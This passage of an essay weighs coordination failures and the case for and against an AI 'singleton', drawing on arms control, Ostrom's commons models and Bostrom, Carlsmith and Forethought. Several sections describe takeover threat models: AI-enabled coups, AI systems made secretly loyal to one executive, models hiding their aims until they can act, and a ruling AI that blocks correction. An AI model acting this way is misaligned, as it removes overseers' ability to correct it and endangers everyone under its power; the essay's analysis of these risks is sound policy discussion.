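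Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and its secrecy helped bring about the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

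Payoffs alone may not decide whether rivals stay trapped, since better monitoring can make agreement possible. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, benefited from such monitoring. Every country has joined it, and use of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Air samples pointed to eastern China as a major source, so finding the cheating didn't require access to military bases. Emissions soon fell again.

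The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Mike, by contrast, made an extra $300 a month by staying out of Steve's pact. But the protocol dealt with an easier problem than nuclear weapons, because industry found substitutes and no country's survival depended on refrigerants.

### Two tests from November 2026

On 21 November, after more than a decade of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They haven't decided whether the rules will be legally binding. Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban.

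Autonomous weapons also look hard to inspect. The same drone can fly with or without a person approving each strike, and an inspector who read its software to find out which would learn a lot about how it fights.

In the second test, one company acted alone. On 30 November Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

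That is hard to reconcile with Alexander's claim that intense competition leaves nobody any choice. By Amodei's description, the competition is already nearly that intense, which weakens the reply that it isn't intense enough yet.

The benefit of acting alone looks small, however, because other companies go on training in the meantime, much as one farmer's filter saves each of his neighbours only a dollar. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's post a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he expects such a slowdown to require an international agreement. If he is right, how much Anthropic's delay matters will depend mostly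 on whether it makes such an agreement, or similar delays by rivals, more likely.

### If one failure is enough

Alexander could accept these successes and keep his conclusion. Törbel's rule worked for cows, which are easy to count and which nobody can copy quickly. The failures were also survivable. When the fishermen at Bodrum overfished their waters, people elsewhere still had fish, and the world survived the Soviet germ weapons programme. A superintelligent AI that took control might leave nobody able to try cooperating again.

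A good record of cooperation is only limited reassurance if a single failure would be final. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of such a failure in each decade. The chance of at least one is then 40% over a century and 92% over five centuries. But if people learn to halve the risk every decade, starting from the same 5%, the total chance never rises above about 10%. So the fact that one failure would be enough justifies fatalism only if the risk also stays high whatever people do.

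Alexander's third premise implies that technology will increase the risk. The evidence from arms control is mixed. Satellites and air sampling made cheating easier to catch, but AI may be harder to monitor than missiles because the same chips and software can serve a hospital or an army. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for governments, which may want to limit a technology's military uses but keep its civilian ones.

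## The case against a singleton

Alexander's answer to a technology that could make one failure irreversible is to end the competition everywhere and for good. Nick Bostrom had argued for something similar ten years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines people who have copied their minds into computers and compete for work. One of them could save time by paying specialist programs to do her arithmetic, handle language and make her personal decisions. Anyone who kept doing these things herself would be like a hobbyist, and more efficient rivals would eventually displace her. Bostrom thinks this could end in a rich and busy society with no conscious beings in it.

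A country could tax this kind of outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoyed life. But the policy would make the country less productive, and like Warg Franklin's refuge, it would lose out to its neighbours. Selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", Bostrom writes, so only a power with no rivals could keep such a policy going. But he is more careful than Alexander about whether competition would lead to this future. He sees no strong reason to think it would or wouldn't, and the need for a singleton depends on the answer.

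### What a singleton could be

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom describes a singleton as having a single highest agency that can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and that people hardly noticed from day to day. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

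Bostrom's definition of a singleton even includes a moral code, if it tells people to favour others who follow it and enough of them do so to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. So an argument against world dictatorship isn't automatically an argument against a singleton. But the wide definition also makes Bostrom's conclusion less dramatic. If a code that people enforce on each other counts as a singleton, then saying that only a singleton can help is close to saying that only worldwide cooperation can.

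Alexander's Gardener combines three claims that people can accept or reject separately. The first is that some problems need worldwide coordination, as the countries that signed the ozone treaty evidently believed. The second is that the coordinating power must be supreme over everything and impossible to remove, though that treaty's institutions are neither. The third is that an AI should hold this power. Most of the objections below dispute only the second and third claims.

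### Can a ruler stand outside the competition?

In the monarchist argument that Alexander considers, a king is an "unincentivized incentivizer", who sets everybody else's incentives and has none of his own. Some of his readers replied by citing the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, who argue that nobody rules alone. A king needs generals, tax collectors and guards, and a rival can always offer them more, so he has to keep paying them. If he needs only a few, private favours are cheaper than good government. The King of the Lake, for example, might let ten henchmen run their farms without filters, so that they each earned $990 a month while the other farmers each earned $690.

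The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that dictators also had to follow the opinion of the wider public or face overthrow. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007), Bryan Caplan, also an economist, argues that Mises seriously overestimated how well the threat of revolution constrains them. If Caplan is right, a typical dictator has to satisfy the people around him much more than the people he governs.

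An AI ruler might be free of both groups. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, notes that even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of them, including the people who helped the ruler into power, and strikes would no longer achieve anything. That would make the ruler as free of incentives as the monarchists hoped. It would also remove a ruler's main reason for caring what anyone else wants, so how the AI ruled would depend on the values it started with.

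Competition could shape those values before the AI took power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers at a leading AI company want their system to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones. Management successfully argues that this would hurt productivity, so the system will help with steps that could later enable a coup. If competition between companies had shaped the Gardener's values in this way, removing its rivals afterwards wouldn't correct those values.

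### How much the ruler would have to know

A ruler with good intentions would still have to work out who was breaking the rules. Elinor Ostrom shows why this matters in *Reflections on the commons* (1990), the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, with the example of two herders who share a meadow. If both limit their herds, each earns 10 units of profit, and if neither does, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder earns one unit more by overgrazing, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

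Ostrom then adds an authority that fines overgrazers 2 units. If it never makes a mistake, overgrazing earns at most 9 and both herders show restraint. But suppose it judges each herder correctly only 70% of the time. Against a restrained neighbour, a restrained herder is wrongly fined 30% of the time and earns 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 on average. An overgrazer is fined 70% of the time and earns 11 − 1.4 = 9.6. Both therefore overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than the zero they would earn with no authority. To prevent this with a fine of 2, the authority has to be right more than 75% of the time.

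That threshold depends on the size of the fine. If the authority judges correctly with probability *p* and charges a fine *F*, restraint beats overgrazing by

(2*p* − 1)*F* − 1,

whatever the other herder does, so the fine has to exceed 1/(2*p* − 1).

| The authority is right | The fine must exceed | A restrained herder then earns about |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1 | 10 |
| 75% | 2 | 9.5 |
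| 70% | 2.5 | 9.25 |
| 60% | 5 | 8 |
| 55% | 10 | 5.5 |
| 52% | 25 | −2 |

A fairly incompetent authority can still prevent overgrazing, and leave the herders much better off, if it punishes harshly. But one that is right 60% of the time would fine innocent herders 40% of the time, and the less accurate it is, the larger the fines have to be. The model also assumes that the authority knows how many animals the meadow can feed and costs nothing to run.

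Real authorities have to hire inspectors and make sure they do their jobs. Ostrom describes countries that nationalised forests which villages had managed with restraint for generations. The governments couldn't employ enough foresters to enforce the new rules, and paid the ones they had so little that many took bribes. Anyone could then exploit the forests, with disastrous effects in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India.

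Ostrom's alternative is a contract that the herders write themselves and pay someone to enforce. Each gains from signing as long as his share of the enforcement cost is less than 10. The herders know the meadow, they can see each other's animals, and each has a reason to report cheating. If the enforcer charges too much or gets the facts wrong, they can refuse to sign. Ostrom acknowledges that this won't always work, since herders can also misjudge a meadow and an enforcer can break his promises.

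A superintelligent AI would presumably make fewer mistakes than a forestry department, but it would have to watch everyone in the world closely to judge them correctly, and that much surveillance would make a bad ruler harder to remove. The herders all want more profit, but people in general want different things, and the AI could not learn from surveillance alone how to weigh art against safety, or one person's idea of a good life against another's.

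### Mistakes that nobody can undo

When a state turns bad, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may invade or overtake it, and a better society abroad may inspire reformers. Bostrom admits that none of this could happen under a bad singleton, because "all the eggs are in one basket". The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* also argues that people can't escape a world government by emigrating.

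In a 2005 Econlib post introducing his work on this danger, Caplan wrote that the best thing to say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people resume relatively normal lives after Mao died. Both countries also had richer and freer countries to compare themselves with. An AI ruling the whole world need not die and would have no other countries to be compared with. Forethought warns that a human dictator could achieve similar permanence by leaving AI systems to pursue his goals long into the future.

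Caplan's chapter from this work, *The totalitarian threat* (2008), appeared in a volume on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. In it, Caplan considers whether a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for another thousand. On Econlib (2008), he called a world totalitarian order probably more likely than most people think. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* lists what such a regime would first have to do, including gain control of much of the world and eliminate both foreign rivals and domestic resistance. An existing singleton would already have done most of this before anyone captured it.

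The capture could happen while engineers were still building the AI, so that a Gardener that appeared to serve humanity actually served the person who built it. Forethought describes a chief executive who has replaced his staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation then designs the next, until secretly loyal systems are running an army. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them.

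Carlsmith discusses this kind of danger in *When "yang" goes wrong*, where "yang" is his word for the urge to take control rather than trust and let go. He thinks Alexander is prepared to "risk Stalin, at least substantially". He also notes that the Gardener awkwardly resembles the AI that turns everything into paper clips. Both want to rule the universe, so the complaint that the paper-clip maker is greedy for power applies to the Gardener too, and they differ only in what they want the power for. Carlsmith points out that people have long distrusted anyone who seeks that much power, even for a good cause. The experience of oppression, including Stalin's, helped to produce traditions of individual rights, pluralism and checks and balances.

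Checks and balances were developed to restrain human rulers, who are often vain and corrupt, but they also guard against honest mistakes about what is good. An AI might be neither vain nor corrupt and still act on such a mistake. If the Gardener's makers misunderstood human values even slightly, they would need a way to correct the error, and a ruler that can prevent every threat to its supremacy can also prevent the correction.

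### The race to be first

Alexander's plan needs one AI system to pull far ahead of the rest. If governments and companies believe that whoever leads at that moment will rule everything, they have more reason to hurry.

A standard economic model of contests shows how much more. Suppose that two equally able rivals each win with a probability equal to their share of the total effort, and that winning is worth *W* and losing *L*. A rival who spends *a* against an opponent's *b* can expect

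*L* + (*W* − *L*)*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

When both choose their best effort, each spends (*W* − *L*)/4, so effort depends on the gap between winning and losing. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, each spends 25. If the two could guarantee the loser 40 and leave the winner 60, each would spend only 5. As in the dollar auction, the loser's effort is wasted, and in a race to build AI some of the "effort" would probably be skipping safety work.

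Bostrom acknowledges part of this problem. He says creating a singleton by force could be risky and cause heavy losses when its opponents still have significant power, although trying to prevent one could be risky too. He prefers a singleton that forms before anyone has a decisive lead, because it could share the benefits more fairly. But nobody could enforce a promise to share once the winner was supreme. Countries would have to build a guarantee of sharing into the singleton from the start, perhaps by making it an alliance in which several members kept real power.

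Defenders of the singleton can fairly reply that if a lead in AI would let one country dominate the others, refusing to talk about singletons won't slow anyone down. So this objection counts much more against creating a singleton by winning a race than against creating one by agreement.

### What competition is good for

Alexander himself later wrote about what a world without competition would lose. His *Studies On Slack* (2020) uses "slack" to mean freedom from competitive pressure, and begins with a planet of eyeless animals. An eye has three parts, which must evolve in order and are useless until all three are present. Each part requires an animal to eat 1% more food. Under perfect competition, an animal with only one part always loses to its neighbours, so eyes never evolve. With no competition, a few animals might develop eyes by luck, but the eyes wouldn't spread. Eyes therefore need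 an intermediate level of competition.

The same essay gives examples of this balance in business. Xerox and Bell Labs made some of their most important inventions while they or their parent companies had monopolies, because they could wait years for research to become profitable. The retailer Sears reorganised itself into departments that competed and charged each other for services, which helped to ruin it. But some Communist countries gave each industry a single state monopoly, and that failed too. These are anecdotes, and Alexander warns that some of his other historical claims are amateur speculation.

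His explanation of how groups find the right balance is harder to reconcile with the Gardener. Universities that give researchers enough time may produce better work, and other universities can copy them. Competition between groups thus improves the rules within them. Similarly, people could tell that state monopolies were failing partly by looking at other countries that were doing better. A singleton has no outside competitor whose better results could show that its rules are bad.

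Bostrom anticipated this objection and suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. They could try different rules and learn from each other, as universities do. But the singleton would decide which experiments to allow, and its own constitution could never be tested against a rival.

### Many authorities instead of one

The main alternative is polycentric governance, in which many overlapping authorities govern and none is supreme over everything. Elinor Ostrom developed the idea with her husband, Vincent. In a large city, for example, a big police agency may be best at some services and small local forces at others. Like the herders, local forces may know things that a central office doesn't, and if one authority fails, people may still be able to turn to another.

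Forethought recommends something close to this for AI. It wants companies to share their most advanced systems with several independent groups, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. No single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Governments should also avoid putting AI development into one centralised project unless they need to in order to reduce other risks. That exception matters because Bostrom thinks the other risks could be very large.

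His argument for this is known as the vulnerable world. As Carlsmith summarises it, a world is vulnerable if some technology will destroy civilisation as long as police can't reliably stop people before they act, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few want to kill everyone. If a million people could each make a civilisation-ending germ in a basement, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year, the chance that at least one did so that year would be 63%.

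Polycentric governance looks weak against such a threat because it fails if any one government fails. If 200 governments each had a 99% chance of stopping their own citizens, and their failures were independent, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 13%. A single authority with a 99% chance of stopping everyone worldwide would do far better, as long as it didn't become a threat itself.

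How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting depends on how dangerous the world would be without a singleton. If a permanent tyranny were as bad as a final failure, a singleton with a 50% chance of turning tyrannical would be better than a constant risk of final failure that adds up to 92% over five centuries. It would be much worse if people kept halving that risk, holding the total to about 10%. Nobody knows the real chances well enough to settle the matter, but Alexander's claim that a singleton is the "only way" assumes something close to the higher risk.

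Even a vulnerable world might need only a narrow authority. A world body with the power to inspect laboratories and stop bioweapons wouldn't have to control taxes, art or family life. Carlsmith is sympathetic to limits of this kind, and thinks that if the reasons for banning basement bioweapons also apply to AI, people should accept that AI should be restricted too. But narrow powers can be hard to keep narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that saving humanity would take an act about as powerful as burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, though he doesn't recommend that particular act. Carlsmith asks what else somebody with that much power could do.

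The other reply is that dispersing AI among many owners might recreate the traps Alexander wanted to escape. If each of ten countries had a superintelligent AI, each might have to give its system more control to keep up with the rest. Bostrom adds that countries might give up early on what they value, because they could see that they would lose if they kept it. He also doubts that private generosity would preserve what they value, because one person's contribution would make hardly any difference.

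That danger is real, but rivalry between AI systems might not resemble rivalry between rats. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky, despite his pessimism, seems to expect sufficiently rational agents to avoid multipolar traps. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to prove to each other that they were permanently committed to an alliance, something people have never been able to do. Some of those that still valued art and friendship could then secure a safe place on the winning side. He counts the resulting alliance as a kind of singleton, but it would grow out of bargaining between many powers, with no Gardener installed above them. Humans would probably need to bargain while they still had something to offer, since an alliance of AI systems that no longer needed them would have little reason to let them in.
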